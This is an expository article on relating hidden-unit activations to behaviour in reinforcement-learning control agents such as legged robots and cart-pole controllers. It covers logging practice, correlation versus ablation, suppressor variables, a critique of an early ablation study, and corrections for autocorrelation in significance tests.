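# Relating Neural Activation Patterns to Behaviour in Reinforcement-Learning Control Agents

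## Control agents, their activations, and three kinds of claim

A control agent is an artificial neural network that has learned by trial and error to move a body, either a real robot or one simulated in a physics engine. Typical tasks are walking, climbing stairs and handling objects. Designers choose the network's size, its inputs and a score for good performance, but they don't write the rules of movement. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, until the body moves well. A small walking controller has about 190,000 weights, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about how the robot walks.

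Researchers study these agents roughly as physiologists study a nervous system. They record the activity inside the network while the body moves, look for patterns that accompany particular movements, and then alter the activity to see what happens to the movement. Finding patterns is easy, but working out what they mean is harder and requires some knowledge of how the agent runs from moment to moment.

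### One time step of a walking robot

Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, define a controller, or policy, as the component that receives observations from sensors and sends commands to the effectors, which in a robot are the motors. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained the simplest kind of policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In simulation, the policy acts 50 times a second, and each of these time steps runs the same way.

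The step begins with the observation, a list of 48 numbers. Twelve concern the trunk: its linear velocity, its rotation, the direction of gravity relative to it, and the velocity the user commanded. The other 36 are the twelve joint angles, the twelve joint velocities and the policy's twelve outputs from the previous step. The list contains no camera image or map of the ground.

All 48 numbers go to each of the 512 units in the first hidden layer ("hidden" because it lies between input and output). A unit is an artificial neuron, and what it does is simple arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the Go1 policy that curve leaves positive sums alone and flattens negative ones towards −1. The number that comes out is the unit's activation at that time step. The 512 activations feed a second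 layer of 256 units, these feed a third layer of 128, and a last weighted sum gives twelve outputs, one per joint. With o for the observation, W for the weights, b for the constants and φ for the curve:

h₁ = φ(W₁o + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = φ(W₃h₂ + b₃), a = W₄h₃ + b₄

Here a is the action, and the three h's are the activity that researchers record. Together, the h's contain 896 activations per time step, or about 45,000 per second.

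Each of the twelve outputs, after scaling, sets a target angle for a joint relative to the robot's normal stance. In the simulator, a small separate network, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz fitted to recordings from the real motors, converts these targets into torques. The physics engine then advances the simulation in ten steps of 0.002 seconds. The feet push on the ground or slip, the trunk tips a little, and the new sensor readings become the next observation.

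This arrangement is a closed loop because actions change the body, and the body changes what the policy receives next. A recorded run through the loop is called a rollout. Anyone interpreting a correlation between a unit's activation and a leg movement has to consider influence in both directions, with only 20 milliseconds between steps.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains the agent using a reward, a number that scores each time step, rather than examples of correct walking. For the Go1, the reward rises when the robot matches the commanded velocity and lifts its feet, and falls when it slips, jerks or hits a joint limit. Training changes the weights to increase the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below one. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set γ to 0.99, so a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.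 They ran 4,096 simulated robots at once, and training took about three hours.

To measure whether an action turned out better than expected, the algorithm needs an estimate of the reward still to come. Most such agents therefore have a critic, which provides this estimate, alongside an actor, which is the policy and chooses the actions. In the Go1 agent, the two are networks of equal size. The critic is needed for training, but a trained robot can walk without it.

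Two features of training affect how the activations should be interpreted. First, the reward can prescribe a rhythm, which makes rhythmic activity in the trained network unsurprising. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, gave their gait term, which scores the timing of foot contacts, twice the weight of any other positive term. Second, training starts from random weights, and a different starting point, or seed, gives a different network, so a unit in one network has no particular relation to the unit with the same number in another. In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) compared walking agents they had trained independently and found that the activations of individual units differed but the overall structure was nearly the same.

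### Networks with and without memory

The Go1 policy is feedforward. As the equations above show, it computes each output from the current observation alone and keeps no internal state between time steps. Once training has fixed the weights, the same 48 numbers produce the same 896 activations, whether somebody has just kicked the robot or it has been walking for an hour. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that feedforward networks have no temporal dynamics of their own. If the activations of a feedforward walker rise and fall with its steps, that is because its observations do too.

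The inputs still carry some information about the past. The Go1's observation, for example, includes the previous action. Rush and colleagues report that engineers commonly add more by stacking several past observations with the current one, or by supplying a clock signal as a reference for the rhythm.

For some tasks, engineers build the memory into the network instead. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained legged robots to cross stairs and rough terrain without terrain sensors. Just before a foot lands, the joints can be in much the same position whether flat ground, a stair edge or an irregular foothold lies below. Each requires a different response, so the controller has to use what happened over the preceding steps to tell them apart. It does this with a recurrent network, which carries some of its activity over from one time step to the next, updating its recurrent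 state s as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, o_t).

In Rush and colleagues' simulation of the four-legged ANYmal robot, the control network has a recurrent state of 128 numbers and receives an observation of 176, of which 140 are depth measurements. The same observation can leave this network in different states, depending on what came before, so explaining a unit's activation requires the history as well as the present input. A recurrent network may also receive an external timing signal. Pan and colleagues give theirs two numbers that encode the gait phase, the position within the repeating cycle of steps. A unit in that network could follow the gait perfectly just by passing on this input.

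### Prediction, cause and mechanism

Suppose a recording from a walking robot shows a unit that is active whenever the left front leg swings and quiet whenever that foot bears weight. Saying that the unit "encodes" or "controls" the swing could mean at least three things: that its activity predicts the behaviour, that changing its activity changes the behaviour, or that its activity is part of a known computation.

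Prediction is the easiest to establish. An investigator records many rollouts, fits the relation between activation and swing on some of them, and checks that it holds on the rest better than chance. Units that do quite different things could pass this check. One might relay the left knee sensor's reading. Another might follow the right hind leg, which swings together with the left front leg in a trot. A unit in the critic could pass too, even if the critic is a separate network that an engineer could delete from the finished robot without changing how it moves.

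To show that the unit affects the swing, an experimenter has to change its activation while leaving the rest of the network's computation intact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's notation to distinguish prediction from causation. A unit u predicts the swing if p(swing | u) ≠ p(swing). A causal claim concerns p(swing | do(u := c)), the probability of a swing when the experimenter sets the unit to the value c. The experimenter can silence the unit (ablation) or set it to an active value (stimulation), and the results can differ. If other units do the same job, silencing this one may change nothing, even though stimulating it lifts the leg. Joshi and colleagues note more generally that a component can be sufficient to shift a behaviour without being necessary for it.

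In a closed loop, the effect of silencing a unit can also be measured at different points. A change in the twelve outputs at the same time step is due to the network alone. A change in how the leg swings half a second later also depends on the body and the floor. If the robot falls over when a unit is silenced, that does not by itself show that the unit had any role in controlling the left leg.

A claim about mechanism requires much more. It must explain which quantities the network computes, how it computes them and how they produce the action, and it must predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. For the swing unit, the claim might be that the unit adds the left hip's angle and velocity, and that this sum crosses zero as the leg reaches the end of its backward stroke. The activation would then raise the knee's target angle through one large output weight, lifting the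 foot. Experiments could prove this explanation wrong. If an experimenter adds 0.1 radians to the hip reading, the swing should start early by an amount that can be calculated in advance. If the experimenter cuts the output weight, the foot should drag, but the unit should keep activating as before for at least the first few steps.

Lindsay proposes much the same standard for neuroscience. She grades an analysis by whether its result is uninterpretable, interpretable but of no use for designing an experiment, useful for designing one, or confirmed by experiment. Even a confirmed prediction may not rule out other explanations. Joshi and colleagues note that several pathways in a network can produce the same behaviour, so finding one does not show that it is the only mechanism. They also warn against reading too much into successful stimulation, because stimulating a direction in the activations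 can control behaviour well even if the direction mixes several quantities or the effect depends on a pathway the network does not normally use.

Researchers sometimes run these claims together. In a pilot study concerned mainly with language models, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of neural networks. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute it to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. There is no evidence that researchers writing about robots are more careful.

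### Why researchers look inside

The most practical reason to study a control agent's activations is that robots fail and their makers want to know why. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) describes a trained policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that could not walk in any of 16 trials once its turning-rate sensor read 0.3 radians per second too high or too low. The diagnosis used only the policy's inputs and actions, which suggests that it is not always necessary to look inside the network. Such a diagnosis can identify the sensor to repair, but explaining why an error of that size stops the robot from walking requires examining what happens between input and output.

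*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines the internal activations of policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. It assumes that such a network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities. If that also holds for walking robots, units as neat as the swing unit in the example may be rare, and researchers would need to look for patterns across many units.

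Trust is another concern, because a robot that has walked well in every test may still have learned a brittle policy. Pan and colleagues observe that successful behaviour is not enough to tell whether a policy has kept the information it will need later or has exploited correlations that happened to hold in training. Reinforcement learning is now the leading approach to legged walking, but Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, describe the representations inside these policies as poorly understood, especially how they relate to the motion of real hardware.

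Neuroscientists also study these agents to find out whether their methods work, since most of the methods come from neuroscience. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) traces how the study of movement in animals developed. Researchers first related the firing of single neurons to muscle activity or to kinematics, the measured positions and velocities of the body. They found that single neurons respond to mixtures of these variables, and to time as well. Researchers then turned to whole populations, using methods that compress the activity of many neurons into a few dimensions and studying the paths this activity follows as a movement unfolds. All of these methods carry over to artificial networks, as does the practice of silencing and stimulating cells. *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) applied many of these methods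 to a simulated rat.

Research on artificial networks has also challenged an assumption in neuroscience at least once. Physiologists long took a neuron's sharp preference for one stimulus as a sign of its importance. Lindsay cites several studies in which such preferences mattered far less to an artificial network's performance than that assumption would suggest, and were sometimes associated with worse performance.

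An artificial network can be read in full, whereas animal experiments record only a sample of neurons. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, twelve laboratories used 699 probes to record 621,733 neurons, pooled from 139 mice, or about 4,500 neurons per animal. Activity that correlated with an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, so such a correlation does little to identify the regions that produce the movement. Probes keep improving, but they still record only a sample. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from mice on 3,072 channels at once and decoded movement from more than 20 brain regions. The difficulty of inferring causes from correlations is also an old one in the field. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience*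 distinguishes correlates from necessary conditions, and adds that a strong correlation cannot by itself establish that the brain causes the behaviour and not the reverse.

An investigator has access to every activation in a control agent at every time step, along with every weight and the exact observation the agent received. Lindsay notes that this exceeds what is possible even in *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. The training objective is also known. Merel and colleagues value this as a rare ground truth, because they can compare the role an analysis attributes to part of the network with what they trained that part to do. Interventions are easy and exact. An experimenter can set one unit out of 896 to zero, restart the simulation from the same instant with the same random numbers, and compare the two runs. No animal can serve as its own untouched control in this way. Rush and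 colleagues ran 100 copies of one policy for each walking condition, and shoving the robot took no more effort than an ordinary run.

Some of this is lost on a physical robot. Investigators can still read the network, but they can't read the full state of the body directly. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had to estimate the real Go1's linear velocity with a filter, whereas the simulator supplies it, and nobody can rewind a real fall. In simulation, an investigator who cannot explain a result can't attribute the failure to an unrecorded brain region, and Lindsay concludes that recording technology was never the only bottleneck.

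## Recording an agent and correlating single units with its actions

An analysis can use only the quantities saved while the agent was running. The choice of what to save matters because several quantities that look like duplicates behave differently in a correlation analysis.

### What to log

The log for the Go1 walking policy begins with the 48-number observation, exactly as it enters the network. Training programs often rescale sensor readings first, so an investigator who saves only the unscaled readings can't reproduce the activations from them.

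At each time step, the recording needs to include both the weighted sum z that enters each hidden unit's nonlinearity (a fixed function) and the activation h that comes out. The most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit therefore outputs 0 at both z = −0.1 and z = −5. Only z distinguishes these cases, which matters because at −0.1 a slight change in the observation would switch the unit on.

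The action also needs two entries, one for its mean and one for its random part, because many policies output a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action at random. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, train such policies to make simulated rats, flies and worms copy recorded movements. The sampled action is a = μ + ε, where μ is the mean and ε the random part. If μ and ε have equal variance, a unit that correlates at 0.8 with μ correlates at only 0.57 with a, so an investigator who logs only a will underestimate how strongly the unit correlates with μ. The agent draws ε independently of the activations at that step, so if ε reliably correlates with later activations, the action must have influenced them.

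If the agent has a critic or a recurrent state, the log should include them. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained virtual fruit flies to explore without external reward. At every decision, they saved the processed input, the recurrent states of the actor and critic, and the hidden layers that followed. The log should label the critic's units, since they may not be connected to the motor output.

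The next signals to record are joint angles and velocities, the position and tilt of the trunk, motor torques, foot contacts, and the reward, preferably with each of its terms separate. Contacts need cleaning because a foot may brush the ground in mid-swing or bounce during stance. For a simulated rat, *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) counts a touch as stance only when it coincides with the extension phase of that limb's rhythm generator, which is part of the controller. This works well for measuring step lengths but would be a poor choice for correlating the controller's units with stance, because stance is already defined using the activity of some of those units.

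Timing mistakes are harder to notice. The activations at step t come from the observation at step t, and the body moves only afterwards. If an investigator pairs these activations with joint angles recorded after the physics update, the data are misaligned by one step, and a unit that relays a sensor reading may appear to predict the movement.

Storage space is rarely a reason to save less. At four bytes per number, the Go1's 896 activations take up about 650 megabytes per hour, and saving z as well doubles that.

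### Conditions, episodes and seeds

The weights have to stay fixed during recording. Kutscher and colleagues froze each trained policy and ran it nine times for 30 simulated minutes (18,000 decisions) each. They left out a settling period at the start, and the rat study likewise discards the first 5 seconds of each 15-second run. Discarding the start suits steady walking, but in a task where the agent must swing up a pole, the opening seconds contain most of the interesting behaviour.

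A recording can show how a unit's activity relates to a behaviour only if that behaviour varies during the recording. Nine of the 20 training methods that Kutscher and colleagues compared produced flies that never turned, or turned in only one direction, so it was impossible to compare left turns with right turns inside those networks. A robot that walks straight ahead at one speed poses a similar problem, because everything in it rises and falls with the same step cycle.

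Changing the test conditions can help show whether an agent is tracking distance or counting time steps. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026), an agent moves along a track and has to stop in an unmarked reward zone. At the usual speeds, either strategy would work nearly as well. When Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, the agent still stopped near the right place, which an agent counting time steps would not have done.

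Networks are also hard to compare because each one leads its robot into different situations. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, pooled observations from successful episodes and passed the same sample through every policy, so any difference in the activations came from the networks and not from the situations the robots had encountered.

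Any claim about a kind of agent, rather than one particular agent, requires several training seeds. Kutscher and colleagues trained each of their 20 methods once, so some of the differences between the methods may be due to random starting weights. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used ten seeds for robots that learned several behaviours in turn and eight for robots that only walked.

Units with the same number in different networks are unrelated, so an investigator can't average results from different seeds unit by unit. The algebra in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows why. A layer contributes a sum over its units, so shuffling the units along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. For ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't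 change the behaviour either. The size of an activation is therefore arbitrary, and a large one doesn't show that the unit is important.

### The correlation between a unit and an action

The usual first calculation is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For one unit and one component of the action, over a recording of T time steps, it is

r = Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[ Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² ]

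where h̄ and ā are the averages over the recording. The top grows when the unit and the action are above their averages together and below them together. The bottom rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying a unit's activations by 10 changes nothing. A "dead" unit whose activation never varies puts a zero in the bottom, and r has no value. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues exclude such units.

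For the Go1, correlating 896 units with 12 actions gives 10,752 coefficients. Some will be large by chance, so the largest need a significance test before anyone interprets them.

Pearson's r measures only linear relationships. If an action is normally distributed around zero, a ReLU unit that equals the action when it is positive and 0 otherwise has r ≈ 0.86 with the action. A unit that equals the action's absolute value has r = 0, even though the action completely determines the unit's activation.

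An investigator can also shift one series against the other in time and compute r(k), the correlation between hₜ and aₜ₊ₖ, for a range of lags k. In a feedforward policy, a unit's direct effect on the mean action occurs only at k = 0, because both come from the same pass through the network. Correlations at other lags arise through the body, the rhythm of the movement or the inputs. The Go1's observation includes its previous action, so a unit that only relays that input will correlate perfectly with the action one step earlier.

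In rhythmic movement, the lag between two signals does not reliably show which one leads. For example, in a gait that repeats every 24 time steps, a unit might peak 6 steps after a hip command. If both signals are sinusoidal, their correlation at lag 0 is zero. The correlation is 1 when the unit is compared with the command 6 steps earlier, and also 1 when it is compared with the command 18 steps later. The unit can therefore be described as following the command by a quarter of a cycle or preceding it by three quarters, and the correlations cannot distinguish between the two.

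Activity that predicts an action long in advance can also mislead. In the best-matching agent of Kutscher and colleagues, internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. But that agent kept one "skill", an extra input that selects a style of exploring, for the whole half hour. If a fly habitually turns right, its turns can be predicted however far ahead, and Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the recurrent state may carry the ongoing strategy rather than the next movement.

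### Three units and one action

Even with perfect data and the right lag, a correlation can rank units in the wrong order. Three units are enough to show it.

Let s and n be two independent signals that vary around zero with equal variance σ². Say s is the correction a leg needs, and n is the rocking of the trunk. One unit follows a sensor that picks up both, so h₁ = s + n. Another follows the rocking with its sign reversed, so h₂ = −n. A third has the clean correction, h₃ = s, but no connection to the motor. The action adds the two connected units:

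a = h₁ + h₂ = (s + n) − n = s

| Unit | Activation | Weight on the action | Correlation with the action | Variance of the error after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | s + n | 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 2σ² |
| h₂ | −n | 1 | 0 | σ² |
| h₃ | s | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation of h₂ with the action is zero because n and s are independent. But silencing h₂ (setting it to zero, which is also its average) lets the rocking reach the leg. The action becomes s + n, and half of its variance is noise. Silencing h₃, which correlates perfectly with the action, does not change the action. In real networks, the value a unit is set to affects the result.

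A more careful statistical method won't solve this problem. A regression that predicts the action from all three units together can't separate their effects, because h₁ + h₂ always equals h₃. The formula a = h₃ fits the recording exactly as well as a = h₁ + h₂. To decide between them, the investigator has to look at the weights or intervene.

Statisticians would call h₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good predictor has to correct for age, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses nearly the same arithmetic as the three units, with inputs s + d and d and weights 1 and −1, but draws the opposite warning, that a large weight doesn't show that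 an input carries the signal. For this reason, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) lists the features that relate statistically to the target separately from those that influence the model. A suppressor has no association with the target, which distinguishes it from a confounder. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, a confounder influences both the target and another feature and so creates a misleading association between them.

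Trained agents contain units that resemble h₂. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays the video game Pong with three active units in a 64-unit layer. For each unit, he measured how far its activity separates the moves "up", "down" and "stay", relative to its variation within each move. Two units had values of 0.72 and 0.80. Unit 54 had a value of 0.014, so its activity barely separates the moves, but silencing it reduced the agent's game score from +19.4 to +7.4.

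Norton's explanation is that unit 54 encodes expected reward, with which it correlates at 0.52, and that the actor and critic share this layer. This is incomplete, because the critic's estimate plays no part in choosing moves once training is over, so the damage must affect play through the actor. Unit 54 might correct the other two units, as h₂ corrects h₁, or change how later units respond to them, but Norton's correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities.

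He also found something like h₃ in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where an agent can do fairly well by pressing "up" all the time. One of his Freeway networks had four active units, and removing all four changed its score from 22.0 to 21.9.

Hawes and Nolan made the comparison more systematically in their 512-unit recurrent agent. They computed each unit's correlation with position on the track, then silenced its output to the other recurrent units and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. They fed the network prepared inputs at constant speed so that differences in behaviour couldn't affect the result. Units with similar activity profiles had markedly different effects on stopping.

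### An early study: three tasks with carts and pendulums

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, were among the first to combine unit–action correlations with ablation in control agents. They acknowledge taking the approach from neuroscience, where researchers have long compared healthy and damaged brains.

The researchers used three standard simulated tasks. In cart-pole swing-up, the agent moves a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. In pendulum swing-up, the agent turns the pendulum directly instead of moving a cart. In cart-pole balance, the agent only has to keep the pole up. For each task, the researchers trained one agent for 800,000 time steps. The actor network had two hidden layers, with 400 and then 300 ReLU units, and no memory.

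They damaged an agent by setting a block of consecutive units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the run. Block sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer. They recorded the return (the total reward of an episode) and rescaled it so that the intact agent scored 1. They also computed Pearson's r between each unit's activation and the action over the episode, and summarised each layer by the mean and variance of its coefficients.

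| Task | Silencing in the 400-unit layer | Silencing in the 300-unit layer | Correlations that went with high returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Slow, steady decline as blocks grow | Sharp decline even with small blocks | Low variance |
| Pendulum swing-up | Slow, steady decline as blocks grow | Little effect up to a third of the layer | High mean and high variance |
| Cart-pole balance | Little effect up to half the layer | Sharp decline even with small blocks | Low mean and low variance |

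Some blocks made no difference, and Meyes and colleagues suggest this is because the network had spare or duplicated units. A few blocks raised the return, which they suggest is because some units were working against each other. They don't report the spread over repeated episodes, so a small gain could also be due to chance.

Meyes and colleagues' best-known result comes from cart-pole swing-up, where most units of the intact agent correlated only weakly with the action. Silencing a block of 5% of the units usually left the correlations and the return roughly unchanged, but silencing units 100 to 119 raised the correlations, and the agent failed. They concluded that robust control depends on many units that each contribute a little, and that specialised units are a sign of fragility. They saw a parallel in image classifiers, where networks that memorise their training examples rely more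 on selective units.

The pendulum agent showed the opposite pattern, with its highest returns when correlations were strong and varied. Some blocks that strengthened the correlations beyond their level in the intact agent improved the return further. Meyes and colleagues infer that swinging up a pendulum requires units with specific roles, while controlling a cart requires generic ones.

### How far the inferences hold

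All of these results come from one agent per task, as Meyes and colleagues acknowledge when they call the universality of their results "strongly limited". Each point in their correlation plots is a damaged copy of one of three networks. The difference between the pendulum and the carts could come from the tasks, but it could equally come from the networks' random starting weights. The same uncertainty applies to their suggestion that the 400-unit layer represents swinging up and the 300-unit layer represents controlling the cart. They infer this by comparing which tasks suffer from damage to which layer, and no single network in the study shows both halves of the pattern. Training ten agents per task would help test these interpretations, as would silencing a block only during the swing-up, or only during the balancing, in the same agent.

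The blocks are arbitrary groups, because neighbouring units in a fully connected layer share nothing except adjacent numbers, and shuffling them leaves the behaviour intact. Meyes and colleagues compare the moving block to a filter sliding over an image, but such a filter makes sense because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of the world. Units 100 to 119 are just one of about 3 × 10³³ possible groups of 20, so it would have been better to draw many groups at random. The blocks also overlap heavily. A 30% block covers 120 of the 400 units and moves ten units at a time, so a unit near the middle of the layer falls into 12 blocks, and the layer has room for only three blocks that don't overlap.

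The paper reports 29 ablations both for blocks of 30% and for blocks of 5%. The number of block positions is (layer size − block size)/10 + 1, rounded down, which gives 29 for 30% blocks in the 400-unit layer and for 5% blocks in the 300-unit layer. But the correlation analysis with 5% blocks includes a block of units 100 to 119. That is 20 units, or 5% of the 400-unit layer, which has 39 such positions. Either the analysis omits ten cases or the number is a mistake, and the paper doesn't make clear which.

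The account of units 270 to 289 is also inconsistent. Silencing them made the agent fail, and Meyes and colleagues first describe a general rise in correlations, as with units 100 to 119. A page later they report a small mean and variance for the same case, and they extend their hypothesis so that unusually weak correlations also predict failure. When the pendulum result is included, both high and low correlations can accompany either success or failure, depending on the task. The hypothesis needs to be tested on new agents because it is flexible enough to fit all of these results.

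If r keeps its sign, neither its mean nor its variance across a layer is enough alone to measure how strongly the units correlate with the action. A layer with half its units at +0.9 and half at −0.9 has a mean of 0, and a layer with every unit at +0.9 has a variance of 0. The average of r² measures the strength of correlation in both cases, and it equals the squared mean plus the variance.

The biggest problem in interpreting a changed correlation is that the agent's failure can cause the change. Meyes and colleagues treat the distorted pattern as part of the reason the agent fails. But a damaged agent that drops the pole then observes a spinning pole, a cart at the end of its rail and other things the intact agent rarely meets, so its correlations come from a different set of observations. Suppose a unit's activation is the action plus an unrelated fluctuation with a standard deviation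 of 1. While the agent makes gentle corrections and its actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit correlates with the action at 0.45. If the agent loses control and throws the cart back and forth, so that its actions have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation rises to 0.89, even though the unit's relation to the action hasn't changed.

Researchers can check for this by feeding the damaged network the observations recorded from the intact agent, just as Jhunjhunwala and colleagues give all their networks the same inputs. Any correlations that still change must change because of the damage itself, but even these may not reveal what any surviving unit does. In the three-unit example, silencing h₂ changes the action, which raises h₁'s correlation with it from 0.71 to 1, although the signals s and n are the same and h₁ behaves exactly as before.

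### Maps of activity over an episode

Correlations over a whole episode don't show when an agent goes wrong, so Meyes and colleagues also plotted each of 1,000 time steps as a point on a plane, based on all the activations of a layer at that step. They used a method called UMAP, which is designed to place time steps with similar activity near each other.

For the cart-pole swing-up agent, the map follows the course of the episode. The points trace one path during the swing-up, then jump to another when the cart reaches the end of the rail and reverses. During balancing they alternate between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. These paths merge when the cart and pole come almost to rest, and separate again when the pole starts to tip. In damaged agents the points leave these paths around the time control fails, and an agent whose pole spins continuously produces a ring. The maps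 are useful for showing where an episode goes off course.

Meyes and colleagues expected the network's activity to settle as the pole did, and were surprised that very similar states produced such different activations. They suggest that the same state may produce different activity depending on when the network receives it.

A feedforward actor can't do this, because the same observation always produces the same activations. The observations on the two paths must therefore differ. For example, a pole leaning one degree left and a pole leaning one degree right look alike to a person watching, but they require opposite pushes, so a good controller has to separate them sharply. UMAP may also exaggerate the gap, since it preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances. A direct check would compare the distance between observations with the distance between activations for pairs of time steps.

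An orderly map may not be a product of training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) used a different projection method to map the activity of policies for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. Some policies received camera images, and others received a compressed code that a separate network had learned from such images. With the compressed code, a policy with random weights produced a map about as orderly as a trained policy's, with time steps of similar reward close together. This held for four ways of choosing the random weights. With raw images, the untrained policy's map showed no such order, so the structure in the first case was already present in the compressed code.

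The cart-pole agent's input is also a few smoothly changing physical quantities, so an untrained network might well turn them into smooth paths too. Meyes and colleagues compared their intact agents with damaged ones but not with untrained ones. Passing the recorded observations through a network with random weights would show how much of the map's structure comes from the motion of the cart and pole rather than from training.

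## Testing whether a correlation could arise by chance

The standard significance test for a correlation treats each time step as a separate piece of evidence. If two series are unrelated, and each value is independent of the one before it, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of time steps. At a 5% risk of a false positive, r is significant when it lies more than 1.96/√N from zero. For N = 1,000, which is 20 seconds of the Go1 walking, that threshold is about 0.06.

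Activations and joint angles don't meet the assumption that observations are independent. A leg can't jump to a new position in 20 milliseconds, so each joint angle is close to the last one, and the activation of a unit that receives the joint angles usually changes smoothly too. A thousand successive values therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

### Counting the independent samples

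The correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by one time step is its lag-one autocorrelation. Suppose a unit has lag-one autocorrelation a and a joint has b. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula from 1935, due to the statistician Bartlett, for the number of independent samples that would be worth as much as the recording:

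N_eff = N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

The formula follows from r being a sum of products of the two series. If the series are unrelated and their autocorrelations at lag k are aᵏ and bᵏ, products k steps apart have correlation (ab)ᵏ. Summing over all k in both directions gives 1 + 2(ab + a²b² + …) = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab), and the variance of r is multiplied by this factor.

With N = 1,000 and a = b = 0.95, N_eff is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. The 5% threshold for r rises from about 0.06 to about 0.27. A unit's correlation of 0.2 is six standard deviations from zero in the naive test, but a correlation that large is unremarkable between two unrelated series this smooth. Recording ten times as often doesn't help, because N rises to 10,000 but a and b rise to about 0.995, so N_eff is still about 51. If either series has no autocorrelation, ab is zero and the ordinary test is correct.

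Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans to show how much this matters. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with the activity of 114 regions in another person's, where any relationship must be accidental. About 35% of the correlations were significant under the ordinary test. With a more general correction they developed, this fell to 2.6%.

Bartlett's formula assumes that each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new random noise. It fails for series that drift without returning, such as a random walk, where each step adds a random amount to the running total. A robot's heading can drift like this if nothing corrects it. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, note that the variance of Pearson's r between two such walks stays at about 0.241 (a standard deviation of 0.49) however long the walks are. The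 threshold shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer, so false positives become more likely. Xie and Zhu proved that replacing the values with their ranks, a common precaution against outliers, doesn't fix this.

### A rhythm that everything follows

The formula also fails for walking. Suppose a unit and a joint both follow sine waves at the stride frequency, sin(ωt) and sin(ωt + φ), where φ is the phase difference between them. Their product is

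sin(ωt) · sin(ωt + φ) = ½ cos φ − ½ cos(2ωt + φ)

The second term averages to zero over whole cycles. Each wave has a variance of ½, so r = cos φ, which ranges from 1 for waves in step to −1 for waves half a cycle apart.

This result doesn't depend on the length of the recording. If the phase difference φ is random, |r| exceeds the naive threshold of 0.06 in 96% of cases and the corrected threshold of 0.27 in 82%. The variance of cos φ is ½, which is what two independent samples would give.

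Shifting one series by k time steps changes the correlation to cos(φ + ωk). In a stride of 24 time steps, some shift always brings the two waves within 7.5 degrees of each other, which makes r at least 0.99. Every unit that follows the gait will then correlate with every joint at some lag, so anyone who searches for the best lag can find a "knee unit" almost anywhere in the network.

These correlations would appear again in the next recording, so they aren't due to sampling chance, but they show only that the unit and the joint both follow the stride. It would be more useful to test whether the unit's activity gives any information about the knee beyond what the robot's position in its stride already gives.

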